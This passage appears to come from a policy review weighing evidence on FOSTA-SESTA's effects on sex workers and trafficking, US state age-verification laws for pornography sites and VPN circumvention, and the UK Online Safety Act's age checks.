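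Prosecutors hardly used the new offence. GAO counted at least 11 federal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who ran sites in this market. Only one, against the owner of CityXGuide in June 2020, included the aggravated charge. GAO left the failed 2019 case out of its count because it involved only the basic charge. Justice Department officials explained that the law was new, it could not apply to conduct before April 2018, and the older charges worked well. They still saw the new offence as useful because its 25-year maximum is longer than the five to 20 years typical of the older laws, and an extra charge gives a jury another way to convict.

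By March 2021, prosecutors had not sought restitution for any victim under the new offence. One person had sued for $26 million in damages under it, and a court had dismissed the case. GAO's figures end at that date and exclude suits that victims brought under older trafficking laws using the new exception to Section 230.

### Did the closures lead to more violence?

The main evidence that online sex ads save lives comes from long before FOSTA-SESTA. During the 2000s, Craigslist opened an "erotic services" section in different cities at different times. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, used this staggered rollout to estimate the section's effect. They concluded that it probably reduced killings of women by 12–18% and reported rapes of women by 7–9%. They suggest that sex workers were safer because more of them met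 clients indoors, and because they screened clients better and found suitable ones more efficiently.

Journalists and campaigners used early drafts of this research to argue against FOSTA-SESTA, but the estimates later changed considerably. The 2017 draft reported a 17.4% fall in homicides and a modest fall in rapes. A 2019 draft lowered the homicide figure to 10% and dropped the finding on rape, which returned in the published article. Some change is normal when researchers revise their methods, but these changes suggest that the size of the effect depends on choices in the analysis.

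Feifer and colleagues criticised the two drafts in *Dignity*, a journal on sexual exploitation. Their strongest objection is that the reported fall in killings was too large to be explained by fewer killings of sex workers. The drafts measured killings of all women, because police rarely record whether a victim sold sex. Only 49 of the 31,250 homicides in the data had a note linking them to prostitution. Other researchers have estimated that sex workers make up about 2.7% of American women who are killed. The cities in the 2019 draft had 1,754 female homicides in 2001, so by that estimate about 47 of the victims were sex workers. A 10% fall meant about 175 fewer deaths a year. Even if Craigslist had prevented every killing of a sex worker, that would have accounted for only about a quarter of the fall.

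The estimate can be right only if the 2.7% figure is much too low or the section also protected many other women. The figure may be that far off, since Cunningham and colleagues point out that most records severely undercount sex workers among murder victims. The section may also have protected other women, but nobody has shown how.

A weaker objection from Feifer and colleagues is that homicide was falling across the country, partly because fewer men were killing their partners. But a difference-in-differences comparison removes a national decline, and Cunningham and colleagues had checked that homicide trends in the cities were parallel before the section opened. They had also found no significant fall in killings of men, or in killings of women by their partners, which a general decline in violence should have produced. The critics say that they did not examine the mathematics. Their stronger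 objection is to treating homicide as a measure of safety. In one Chicago study, half of the women working for escort services said that someone had forced them to have sex. Working indoors may have reduced these women's risk of murder and still left them in great danger.

In *Negotiated Safety?*, Tjaden and Makin (2024) looked for the same pattern with Backpage. They compared measures of interest in the site with female homicide rates in 120 American urban areas from 2004 to 2018, and found lower rates where interest was higher. This agrees with the Craigslist result but is weaker evidence. Interest in Backpage rose and fell for many reasons, some of which may also affect homicide, and the researchers had no staggered opening to help separate those influences from the effect of the site.

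If opening a site for sex ads saved lives, closing two such sites might be expected to lead to more deaths. Zeng and colleagues tested this with their comparison of cities, using police and other records for 2017 and 2018. They found no statistically significant effect on female homicides, reported rapes, prostitution arrests or known cases of sex trafficking. The table gives their estimates, with rough 95% ranges calculated from their coefficients and standard errors.

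| Outcome | Estimated effect of the closures | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −25% to +40% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −19% to +25% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −3% to +8% |

Zeng and colleagues describe these results as precise and conclude that the closures had no causal impact. That conclusion is fairly reasonable for rape, because the data rule out a large rise in reported cases, but it is too strong for homicide and trafficking. Homicides are rare enough that ordinary variation between cities could obscure a rise of a fifth or a fall of a sixth.

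The findings about Craigslist's opening and the 2018 closures can therefore both be right. The benefit that Cunningham and colleagues estimated is equivalent to a fall from 100 killings to between 82 and 88. If the closures had completely reversed that fall, killings would have risen by 14% to 22%, which is within the range for homicides. Rapes would have risen by about 8% to 10%, which is at or just beyond the edge of the range for rapes.

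But there is little reason to expect a complete reversal. When Craigslist opened its section, it gave many sex workers a new way to find clients without standing on a street. By the time it closed its personals, 16 years after the first section opened, there were many alternatives online. A woman who moved her ad from Backpage to a site in Europe could still meet clients indoors and speak to them first. Other sites had replaced most of the lost ads by October 2018, so sex workers probably kept most of any protection that online advertising had given them. The move to other sites limited the law's success against trafficking, but it may also have limited the law's harm.

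The comparison between cities is also limited because it detects only effects that were larger in cities that had relied more on the closed sites. If sex workers everywhere lost the same national database of dangerous clients, and the danger rose equally everywhere, the method would count the rise as part of the national trend. The researchers also had no data on robberies, beatings, threats or lost income, so they could not detect changes in those. Police figures include only reported rapes, and sex workers may have become less willing to report them.

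### What sex workers reported

Surveys of sex workers cover many of these other harms. About 18 months after the law took effect, Blunt and Wolf collected 98 responses online. A partner organisation in western Massachusetts, Whose Corner Is It Anyway, then helped interview 38 people, most of whom worked on the street and had little access to technology. Blunt and Wolf concluded that the law and the loss of Backpage had damaged online workers' finances, safety, health and contact with one another. Like GAO, they could not separate the effects of the two events, so they asked people about life before and after April 2018.

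The online group came through Twitter and DecrimNY, a coalition that works with sex workers in New York, so it probably included many opponents of the law. Of the 98, 68 were white and only 76 gave an address in the United States. Anyone who had lost internet access could not answer, so the sample may also have missed some of the worst cases. The bias could run in either direction.

A larger survey followed in 2022. Call Off Your Old Tired Ethics Rhode Island (COYOTE), a group of current and former sex workers, trafficking survivors and allies, recruited people through social media and by contacting escorts who advertised online. The questionnaire was started by 332 people and finished by 227. Fight for the Future (2025), a digital-rights group, cites the survey's findings that 39% of those who answered said they had experienced more physical and sexual assault since the law passed, and that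 11% had turned to street work, including 21% of those with disabilities.

About 55 of COYOTE's respondents had experienced force, fraud or coercion in the sex trade, and 67% of them reported more violence from clients or people posing as clients. If that held for trafficking victims in general, the law would have harmed the people Congress meant to help. But the sample is small and made up of volunteers, most of whom were presumably not under a trafficker's tightest control, since they were free to fill in a questionnaire.

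The answers help explain how the harm could have happened. Before the law, 68% of respondents had used at least two "blacklists", which are shared databases of violent or dishonest clients. Just after it, 39% did, and four years later the figure had recovered only to 43%. Some said that clients had become too afraid of the police to give their real names or workplaces, which sex workers use to check for a history of violence. Pimps offered protection to people who had lost their usual ways of finding clients. And 43% said they were less likely to give safety advice to a newcomer, partly because they feared that she might be an informer or that a prosecutor might treat the advice as promoting prostitution. The 2023 appeals ruling should have eased the fear of prosecution among sex workers who have heard of it.

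The police also lost informants. In the same survey, 70% said they had become less likely to report an assault, and half said they were less likely to go to the police about a client who brought child pornography.

COYOTE opposed the law, and its survey had the usual limits of a volunteer sample. The survey was open only to people who had worked in the sex trade both before and after the law, which excluded anyone who left for good in 2018. Some of those people may have been glad to leave, and others may have been the worst off. Respondents also had to recall four years that included the pandemic, which disrupted incomes and in-person work independently of the law.

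*440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong* (Majic, Ditmore and Li, 2024) reached more people. According to a summary by the City University of New York's public-health school, *Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says* (CUNY SPH, 2024), the study found that among sex workers who had lost access to a platform, those who were not white, who were disabled, or whose gender did not fit the usual categories were more likely to lose income and safety. This difference between groups is somewhat more informative than a total for the whole sample, because a general dislike of the law would not by itself produce it. The groups may still have differed in other ways, such as how much they earned to begin with.

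Together, the surveys and crime figures make it very likely that some sex workers became less safe in 2018, particularly in the first months, before new sites and blacklists had fully replaced the old ones. They don't support the claim that the law caused a wave of killings. Whether the law made trafficking victims worse off overall depends on how many people it kept from being trafficked, which none of the surveys could measure.

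### The evidence in the law's favour

Zeng, Chen and colleagues tried to measure this indirectly, through prices. Three of the four had worked on the earlier study that found no effect on reported trafficking cases, and they wanted a measure that did not depend on police or charities finding victims. They collected reviews from Erotic Monkey, a site where clients record what they paid and how old the sex worker seemed. The youngest age group a reviewer could choose was 18 to 24, so the researchers assumed that this group would contain nearly all the minors.

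If FOSTA-SESTA made minors harder to sell, fewer would be on offer and their price should rise. Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that hourly prices for the youngest group rose by 7% to 17% relative to prices for older sex workers between July 2017 and December 2018. The two groups' prices had moved in parallel before the law. They also estimated who was probably under 18 from the pattern of ages that different clients had reported, and again found a relative rise. Advertising sites had meanwhile tightened their policies on minors, which could plausibly explain the rise. Zeng, Chen and colleagues believe theirs is the first empirical study to show a benefit from the law.

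The relative price could also have risen because older sex workers charged less, which would be a less encouraging explanation. About a third of COYOTE's respondents said they had lowered their rates after the law. If older sex workers did so more often than younger ones, the gap would widen without any change in the number of minors for sale. The researchers acknowledge that using older sex workers as a comparison group needs more validation. Nobody in the data had a confirmed age, and some versions of the analysis gave results that chance could explain.

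Still, this evidence does not contradict the earlier finding on trafficking cases, because that estimate was too uncertain to rule out a fall of a fifth. Trafficking of minors may have declined even as advertising by adults recovered, since a site that moved to Europe to keep its adult customers would have had good reason to turn away ads likely to attract the FBI.

Supporters also have an argument that does not depend on crime rates. Before 2018, a girl whom traffickers had sold through a website could lose in court without anyone examining what the company knew, as the suit against Backpage showed. People who think a company should answer for knowingly profiting from rape will still think so even though the ads moved elsewhere. Feifer and colleagues go further. They regard the sex trade as inherently violent, so they do not accept that making it easier to advertise can count as protection.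 If a sex worker lost income and left the trade, someone who holds that view would count it as a success, COYOTE would count it as a harm, and better crime data would not settle the disagreement.

Better data would settle some of the others. In December 2019 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Ron Wyden sponsored a bill that would require the Department of Health and Human Services to study how the law and the loss of online platforms had affected sex workers' health and safety. They reintroduced it in March 2022, but Congress has not passed it. Senator Warren's office wrote in a summary of the bill that early findings suggest FOSTA-SESTA "has not worked as intended". In a letter to the health and justice departments, it acknowledged that research had been limited and asked them to carry out a national study without waiting for a new law. Even a well-funded study would lack a representative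 baseline, because no agency had surveyed a representative sample of sex workers before April 2018.

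## Age checks on pornography sites in American states

Unlike FOSTA-SESTA, the state laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages took effect one at a time, starting with Louisiana's in January 2023 and reaching 25 states by the end of 2025. Pornhub blocked access in nearly all of those states, while its two biggest rivals ignored the laws. Researchers could therefore measure how much activity moved elsewhere far better than they could for sex ads, although only among adults.

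### What the laws require

Louisiana's law covers commercial websites on which a "substantial proportion" of the material is harmful to minors. Most states define that proportion as at least a third. These sites must use "reasonable" methods to verify that a visitor is 18 or over. At first only private individuals could sue a site that failed to do so. A second Louisiana law, in August 2023, let the attorney general seek up to $5,000 per day of violation. The 19th (2024), a news outlet covering gender and politics, reported that other states adopted similar laws, some copying the language directly. Texas set higher penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors see the material as a result. The states also differ in which proofs of age they accept and whether sites must delete the data afterwards, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*.

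The one-third threshold leaves out social media sites where pornography is a small part of what people post, and the laws generally exempt search engines, internet providers and cloud hosts. Even perfect enforcement would therefore miss social media sites, where almost as many teenagers regularly watch pornography as on pornography sites. In a survey that Brown and colleagues cite, 44% of the teenagers who deliberately watched pornography did so weekly on pornography sites, and 38% did so weekly on social media.

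### Why the Supreme Court upheld them

The Free Speech Coalition, the pornography industry's trade association, challenged the Texas law together with several companies and a performer. Both sides agreed that Texas may keep pornography from children. But adults have a constitutional right to see much of the same material, and the parties disagreed about how closely a court should examine a law that makes adults prove their age first.

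The trial judge applied "strict scrutiny", under which a state must show that it has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. He blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied an easier test, "intermediate scrutiny", which a law passes if it advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states' power to set an age limit for this material includes the power to ask for proof of age, as shops do. On this view, the burden on adults is a side effect of regulating children's access.

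Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the law singles out speech by its content and burdens adults who want to view it. The Court had applied strict scrutiny in four earlier cases of this kind. She thought the Texas law might well pass that test, but she wanted Texas to show that it had no better option.

Because the majority chose the easier test, evidence that people evade these laws matters less in court. The majority said the law would stand even if filters worked as well or better, and that Texas did not have to deal with social media at the same time. It was enough that Texas would protect children "less effectively" without the law. Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, argues that a law teenagers can easily evade is not substantially related to protecting them. But the Court would probably accept a law that reduces children's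 viewing only modestly.

The ruling may not help states much with other age limits. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, argues that the Court departed from clear precedent but that the effect will be limited, because no other content is protected for adults but not for minors.

### Why some sites blocked and others did nothing

Pornhub's decision to block Virginia surprised at least one of the law's supporters. State senator Louise Lucas, who had voted for the law to protect children, asked on X in June 2023, "Is anyone else's Pornhub not working?" She was frustrated that the site had shut out the whole state instead of checking ages.

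Pornhub had already tried checking ages in Louisiana, where it still uses an outside verification company. It said its traffic there fell by 80%, according to The 19th's *Age verification on porn sites is putting queer adult industry workers at risk* (2025). A fall of that size is believable given an experiment described in slides from a Privacy and Public Policy Conference, in which about 75% of adults who had to show government ID did not verify their age. One participant disliked the idea that an ID could be tied to "what I watch online". A site that checks ages may therefore lose most of its adult visitors, pay for the checks and still face a lawsuit if they fail. A site that blocks the whole state loses the remaining visitors too, but avoids most of the legal risk. Craigslist faced a similar choice in 2018 and closed its personals section.

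For a company that expects no punishment, ignoring the law is more profitable than checking ages or blocking the state. XVideos and XNXX belong to a Czech company, WGCZ Holding, and it was unclear whether American states could successfully sue foreign firms. Foreign ownership cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Pornhub's owner, Aylo, is Canadian. Pornhub was better known and had already been through a scandal over child sexual abuse videos in 2020. Even so, it did not block Texas when an injunction against the law was lifted in November 2023. It blocked the state in March 2024, 17 days after the Texas attorney general sued Aylo.

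Many smaller sites also seem to have ignored the laws. In August 2025, Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* loaded the top million websites from Texas, Georgia and New York and looked for code from 30 known age-verification services. Among sites that labelled themselves as adult, it found such code on 14.8% when loaded from Texas and 13.7% when loaded from Georgia. These figures are lower bounds on compliance, because the search could miss a check that appeared only at login, one that a site had built itself, or a site that complied by blocking the state. But such cases are unlikely to account for most of the other 85%.

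The same researchers questioned the Supreme Court's assumption that verification companies would protect visitors' privacy because they have "every incentive" to. They examined Yoti, the most widely used service, and found that it collected enough detail about a visitor's browser and device to make tracking possible. When a visitor used a credit card, the payment company Stripe also learned which site the person was trying to open. Yoti later said it had fixed that problem. The 19th reports that the laws have also cut performers' incomes and driven some performers out of business.

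### Where the viewing time went

The best estimate of how viewers responded comes from Brown and colleagues. Their Comscore data run from January 2022 to December 2024 and cover the first 15 states with age-check laws. Their main calculation uses the 25 most-used adult sites in the Comscore panel, which accounted for about three-quarters of the time panel members spent on adult sites. They classed a site as compliant if it blocked visitors from those states or checked their ages.

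Before the blocks, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on these 25 sites. The average is low because two-thirds of the devices in the panel never visited an adult site. Pornhub accounted for 1.40 of those minutes and other sites that complied with the laws for 0.99. The remaining 2.29 minutes, or 49%, were on sites that did not comply, chiefly XVideos (0.97) and XNXX (0.78).

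That left 2.39 minutes on compliant sites for the laws to affect. In the second month after a block, time on those sites was 0.98 minutes lower than the comparison states would predict, and time on noncompliant sites was 0.49 minutes higher. The net reduction was therefore

0.98 − 0.49 = 0.49 minutes

Brown and colleagues count the 1.41 minutes that remained on compliant sites as circumvention, mostly through VPNs.

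| What happened to the time | Minutes a week | Share of the 4.68 minutes | Share of the 2.39 minutes on compliant sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance: already on sites that ignored the laws | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Circumvention: stayed on compliant sites | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| Substitution: moved to noncompliant sites | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Cessation: left adult sites | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

Pornhub's own traffic is a poor guide to the total time people spend on adult sites. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, or 0.76 minutes, but time on XVideos and XNXX together rose by 0.47 minutes, offsetting more than 60% of the loss. Pornhub also had only 22% of the time on adult sites to begin with, so even a large fall there could not reduce the total by much.

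Brown and colleagues report the same overall reduction of half a minute as both 10% of the time spent on the top 25 sites and 8% of the 6.34 minutes spent on all adult sites. Their standard error implies a 95% range of about 5% to 11% for the second figure. The reduction grew from 0.21 minutes in the first month to 0.50 in the second, so viewers were not simply returning to the sites during those two months as they found ways round the blocks.

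The estimate for circumvention is less certain. Subtracting Pornhub's 0.64 minutes from the total of 1.41 leaves 0.77 minutes on the smaller compliant sites, which kept 78% of their time. Some of those sites let adults in after an age check, so visitors who obeyed the law would be counted as circumventing it. Brown and colleagues' own figures give Pornhub 59% of the time on compliant sites, which is less than the "vast majority" they cite as the reason such visits are unimportant. They also classified some sites by testing them in May 2026, 17 months after the data end. If a site began to comply only in 2025, they would have misclassified ordinary visits to it in 2024 as circumvention.

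VPN use therefore probably accounts for less than 30% of viewing time. The 0.64 minutes left on Pornhub, about 14% of the total, are better evidence of VPN use, although they include some legal visits from Louisiana and perhaps time spent on the page announcing the block. None of this affects the estimate of how much viewing stopped, which comes from total time and does not depend on how the sites were classified.

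The estimate of cessation would be too high if people had switched to private browsing, which the panel does not record. Brown and colleagues checked for this by looking at the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, and found no increase. Some of the time no longer spent on adult sites may have gone to social media. They estimated that time on TikTok and Reddit rose, but the estimates were imprecise, and the combined change on TikTok, Reddit and X was less than half the size of the fall on adult sites.

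### Did viewers move to worse sites?

Critics often say that age checks push people towards riskier parts of the internet. The Free Speech Coalition says in an infographic that noncompliant sites "exploded" and that traffic went to overseas sites and social media. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that users of sites beyond the reach of American law are more exposed to scams, fake websites and identity theft.

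The critics are right that noncompliant foreign sites gained traffic, but nearly all the substitution went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already the second and third most visited sites of their kind. A typical person who switched went from the market leader to a competitor that millions of Americans already used. Brown and colleagues could see visits to more than 200,000 adult sites and found no meaningful move to fringe sites outside the top 25.

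That competitor could still be worse. In late 2020 Pornhub deleted every video from unverified uploaders, about 80% of its library. In *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, Madio, Mitchell and colleagues found that its traffic fell by 41% within a month and that competing sites absorbed much of the loss. Unlike an age check, the deletion could not be avoided with a VPN, so people who wanted those videos had to go elsewhere. The state laws may be sending more viewers to sites with looser rules about who can upload. Brown and colleagues measured viewing time but not what people watched, so their data do not show whether the viewers who moved saw anything more harmful than before. The laws would have backfired in this way only if the extra harm during the 10% of viewing time that moved to other sites outweighed any benefit from the 10% that stopped.

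The finding about fringe sites also depends on XVideos and XNXX having stayed open. Both are huge and free, so few people had a reason to look further.

### What search data can and cannot show

Studies of Google searches found shifts in the same direction as the browsing data. Lang and colleagues reported in the published version of their paper that three months after the laws passed, searches for Pornhub had fallen by 51%, while searches for XVideos had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. An earlier draft, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, put the fall in Pornhub searches at 46.6% and the rise in VPN searches at 34.2%.

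mlsynth's *Generalized synthetic control*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, describes an independent attempt to reproduce the published results. On Google's scale, where 100 is the peak level of interest, Lang and colleagues had reported a fall of 33.8 points for Pornhub and rises of 27.9 for XVideos, 13.3 for VPNs and 3.5 for the word "porn". The replication matched three of the four estimates to within 0.15 points and the Pornhub one to within 0.7. The calculation is therefore sound, but the numbers are easy to misread.

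Lang and colleagues conclude that the laws probably reduced overall consumption. Pornhub's 51% fall and XVideos' 48% rise do not mean that almost everybody switched, because Pornhub lost more than twice as many minutes as XVideos gained. Searches for "porn" rose slightly, but some of the people searching may only have been looking for a replacement, so the rise does not show that people were watching as much as ever.

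Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, followed searches for longer, using weekly data for every state from January 2022 to September 2025. He compared states before and after Pornhub blocked them. Searches for "VPN" rose by about 47% in the week of the block and stayed clearly higher for about 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and were still about 25% higher 36 weeks after the block, when his charts end.

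A person who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again, so the decline in VPN searches does not mean that VPN use declined. Someone who wants free pornography, however, may search for it every week. The lasting rise in those searches therefore suggests that some people kept looking for alternatives well beyond the eight weeks that Brown and colleagues studied. It does not show how much they watched or whether they were minors or adults.

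Figures from VPN companies and review sites are more dramatic but less informative. The Free Speech Coalition's *Appendix* quotes a 210% rise in demand for VPNs in Louisiana on the eve of its law, compared with the previous 28 days, and a peak of 482% in Montana. If few people in Montana look for a VPN on a normal day, a fivefold or sixfold increase may still be a small number. In Louisiana, Pornhub stayed open to anyone who proved their age, so some of the people looking for a VPN there were probably adults who did not want to show ID.

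*Are You 18?* (Agarwal and co-authors, 2026), a second study of actual visits, compared traffic to 24 popular adult sites in five states with age-check laws and ten without. According to Brown and colleagues' summary, it also found that visits shifted towards noncompliant sites and fell overall. Aggregate traffic cannot show whether individual visitors switched sites. If the data also located visitors by internet address, as Google's data do, VPN use would make the fall look larger than it was.

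### Teenagers and casual viewers

None of these studies observed minors, whom the laws are meant to protect, and Brown and colleagues' two indirect tests gave conflicting results. Viewing fell less among young adults, apparently because they used VPNs more, but it fell more in homes with children, where part of the drop may be in the children's own viewing.

Both tests are weak. In each, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, but the researchers compared many groups, so one or two such differences could be luck. Homes with children also differ from other homes in ways that could affect how the parents respond. The age recorded for a shared computer is the head of the household's, but someone else may have been watching.

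Ford argues that teenagers will evade the laws more easily than adults, and cites a survey in which 41% of children aged 11 to 14 regularly used VPNs. Australian teenagers also report using VPNs to get round their country's social media ban. But a review by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found evidence that VPN use had risen significantly among adults in some places with age checks, and no corresponding evidence for children. Children's VPN use could be high without having risen if many already had VPNs to get past school filters. Researchers also have much less data on children, so a rise could have gone unnoticed.

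Supporters of the laws can reasonably say that a 10% fall is a real effect, especially among adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop. They can add that minutes are the wrong measure for a child who comes across pornography by accident. In Brown and colleagues' summary figures, the heaviest third of the devices that visited adult sites spent about 37 minutes a week on them and accounted for about 95% of the total time. The lightest third spent about eight seconds a week. If the laws had stopped the whole lightest third, total time would have fallen by less than 0.5%.

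The laws could plausibly prevent many first encounters with pornography while barely affecting total viewing. An 11-year-old who clicks on a Pornhub link out of curiosity and finds a block may well give up, while a determined 16-year-old looks for another site. Nobody has tested this, and Brown and colleagues left the lightest users out of their comparison between groups because percentage changes from such a small base mean little. A curious child could also land on XVideos as easily as on Pornhub.

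Ford sets out a way to weigh the benefit to minors against the cost to adults. In simplified notation, a law is worthwhile if

*t* × *T* × *h* > *a* × *A* × *b*

Here *T* and *A* are the numbers of teenagers and adults who watch pornography, *t* and *a* are the shares of each group that the law deters, *h* is the harm avoided for each deterred teenager, and *b* is what each deterred adult loses. Ford estimates that there are about 25 adult viewers for every viewer aged 13 to 17. If the law deters the same share of both groups, the harm avoided for each deterred teenager must be more than about 25 times what each deterred adult loses for the law to do more good than harm.

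Ford thinks the laws fail this test. But he had no data on how many teenagers or adults the laws deter, and his count excludes children under 13, who may be harmed most. The loss to adults may also be small if they can easily use another free site. Many parents would readily accept a ratio of 25 to one, and his calculation doesn't show that they would be wrong.

### Suing the sites that ignore the law

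Supporters' most practical reply is that states have only begun to enforce the laws. XVideos and XNXX faced little legal pressure during the period Brown and colleagues studied, but Florida has since sued both for noncompliance. Nearly half of the viewing time was on sites that ignored the laws, so successful lawsuits could achieve more than any measure against VPNs. The Texas case against Aylo suggests that a lawsuit can change a foreign company's behavior.

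If XVideos and XNXX also blocked these states, more people would probably give up, but others would have to choose between a VPN and a smaller site. This might cause the move to fringe sites that critics expected. Its size cannot be predicted from existing estimates, because they come from a period when the most convenient alternatives were still open. A state could measure it by tracking visits to smaller sites as its lawsuits progress.

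States have also considered acting against VPNs. According to Ford's notes, a Wisconsin bill would make adult sites block visitors who use them. This would affect only the sites that comply. A VPN user blocked from Pornhub could go to XVideos, so some people who now use VPNs to get around age checks would probably switch to sites that don't comply.

### Checking age on the device

Some supporters and opponents of the present laws agree that phones and computers should help check ages. With a device-based check, a phone records its owner's verified age during set-up and sends a signal to any adult site the owner tries to open. The signal comes from the device, so it works even if a VPN hides the location. The conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2025) proposes such a check as one of two layers. It notes that Apple and Google supply the software on 99% of mobile devices, and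 that the big technology companies already verify identities for purchases and security. Aylo also favours device-based checks, which would move much of the work from its websites to Apple and Google.

This approach would address circumvention, the largest gap in the laws' effect on compliant sites. For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose that minors divided their time as the adults in the panel did, that all 1.41 minutes of apparent circumvention became impossible, and that half of that time stopped and half moved to other sites, as happened with the time that did leave compliant sites. The time that stopped altogether would rise from 0.49 minutes to about 1.2, or a quarter of the total. That is probably too optimistic, because people who bother to use a VPN are likely to be keener than those who gave up, so more of them would switch to other sites.

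Some sites would still not comply, and users could still switch to them. Brown and colleagues point out that a site that ignores the law today could also ignore a signal that a visitor is 14. Georgia Tech's researchers make the same objection and add that a child may get help from an adult, willingly or not. For example, a girl using her father's phone would be identified as an adult.

A device could instead refuse to open noncompliant sites. It would then be a filter that needs a list of sites to block, and it would make the same kinds of errors that filters in schools and libraries have made for two decades. Parents can already choose such filters. Ford prefers them to the state laws because filters require no sensitive data, but they protect only the children whose parents turn them on.

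If legislators required an age check on every device, they would also have to decide what counts as a device. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* describes a proposed California law that would apply to all operating systems, including open-source ones such as Linux, which users can modify to remove the check. To keep the rule effective, legislators might be tempted to stop people from installing open-source software, which would affect many people who were not trying to watch pornography.

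## The UK Online Safety Act: age checks, forums and support communities

American states relied mainly on lawsuits to enforce their age-check laws, but Britain gave the job to a regulator, Ofcom, which can investigate and fine sites. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and its main duties took effect in stages during 2025. The Act applies not just to pornography sites but to almost any site where people in Britain can post something for others to read, from Facebook to a forum about hamsters.

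### What a site has to do

Since March 2025, sites have had to assess the risk that users will come across illegal material and take proportionate steps against it. They must also work out whether children are likely to use the site. If so, they must do a second assessment, covering harm to children, and since 25 July 2025 they have had to act on it. In its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom expects most sites that don't already check ages to need this second assessment.

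The strictest rules apply to pornography and to content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A pornography site must check every visitor's age. Any other site that permits this material must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. Ticking a box doesn't qualify, but Ofcom lists seven methods that can, including facial age estimation, photo ID, credit cards and checks through a mobile network. A site doesn't have to check ages if it bans the material and can remove it. These rules don't cover posts about recovering from an eating disorder.

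A large platform can hand all this to its lawyers and engineers. Most of the companies that gave Ofcom a figure for setting up third-party age checks put it in the tens of thousands of pounds, and the median cost per check was about 6p. At 6p each, a forum could check 2,000 members for £120, so most volunteers worry about reading the guidance, writing the assessments and being personally responsible for mistakes, rather than about the checks themselves. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so it is £18 million even for a forum with no income. Ofcom would be very unlikely to fine a hobbyist anything like that, but someone who earns nothing from a forum has even less financial reason to accept a legal risk than Craigslist had in 2018.

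Completing the paperwork does not guarantee that a site is safe. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, complains that large companies play down their risks. Its *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025) reports that Ofcom disclosed results from 34 risk assessments, in which no platform rated itself high risk for material on suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders.

### Pornography sites after July 2025

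The 32 services that Ofcom examined completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. All ten of Britain's most popular pornography sites now check ages. By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had introduced checks or blocked British visitors.

Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Brown and colleagues found a much smaller drop of 8% in American viewing time, but the two figures measure different things. Ofcom's estimate comes from Similarweb, a company that tracks web traffic, and it misses people who switched on a VPN before opening a site. It also counts someone who visits five sites in a day as five visitors, so if that person now proves their age to one site and stops visiting the other four, the count falls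 by 80%. The estimate also lacks a comparison country. Still, some of the fall is probably real. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography since the checks began.

Some viewers moved to sites without checks. In August 2025, 41 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks. By the end of January 2026, 77 did and another seven blocked British visitors, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026*. By June, the number with checks had dropped to 64, and ten sites blocked British visitors. Ofcom attributes the decline to the growing popularity of sites without checks, which pushed others out of the top 100. The number of top 100 sites with neither a check nor a block therefore rose from 16 to 26 in five months.

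In America, Brown and colleagues found no such move to lesser-known sites, perhaps because XVideos and XNXX stayed open there without age checks, while all the leading sites in Britain complied. The British shift also emerged over months, and the American study followed each block for only eight weeks. Ofcom has not shown that the sites gaining visitors carry worse material, although an association of law and technology academics told it that some unregulated sites host pirated or illegal videos.

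Ofcom also has some data on children, which the American researchers lacked. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds. In a month, 8% of them opened a pornography site for at least a second. About half of those children opened only sites with age checks, while the rest, 4% of the panel, opened at least one site where pornography was freely available. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children saw an age check and left.

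Five children visited pornography sites both in this round and in an earlier one, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five tried more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the first round and opened 25 different pornography sites in the second. Five children are too few to show what usually happens. But if the law backfires for some teenagers, it will probably be because they try many more sites, as this boy did, and end up on worse ones than they used before.

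### How many people kept using VPNs

VPN companies reported a rush of new customers in the last week of July 2025. Sign-ups don't show whether those customers kept using VPNs. Daily use is a better measure, but Ofcom's figures for it have changed considerably.

ISPreview's *Ofcom monitoring UK VPN use due to circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025) reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the government in autumn 2025 that daily users of VPN apps had doubled to about 1.5 million, then fallen to about 1 million by the end of September. By November the number was down to 900,000, which suggests that most of the spike was temporary.

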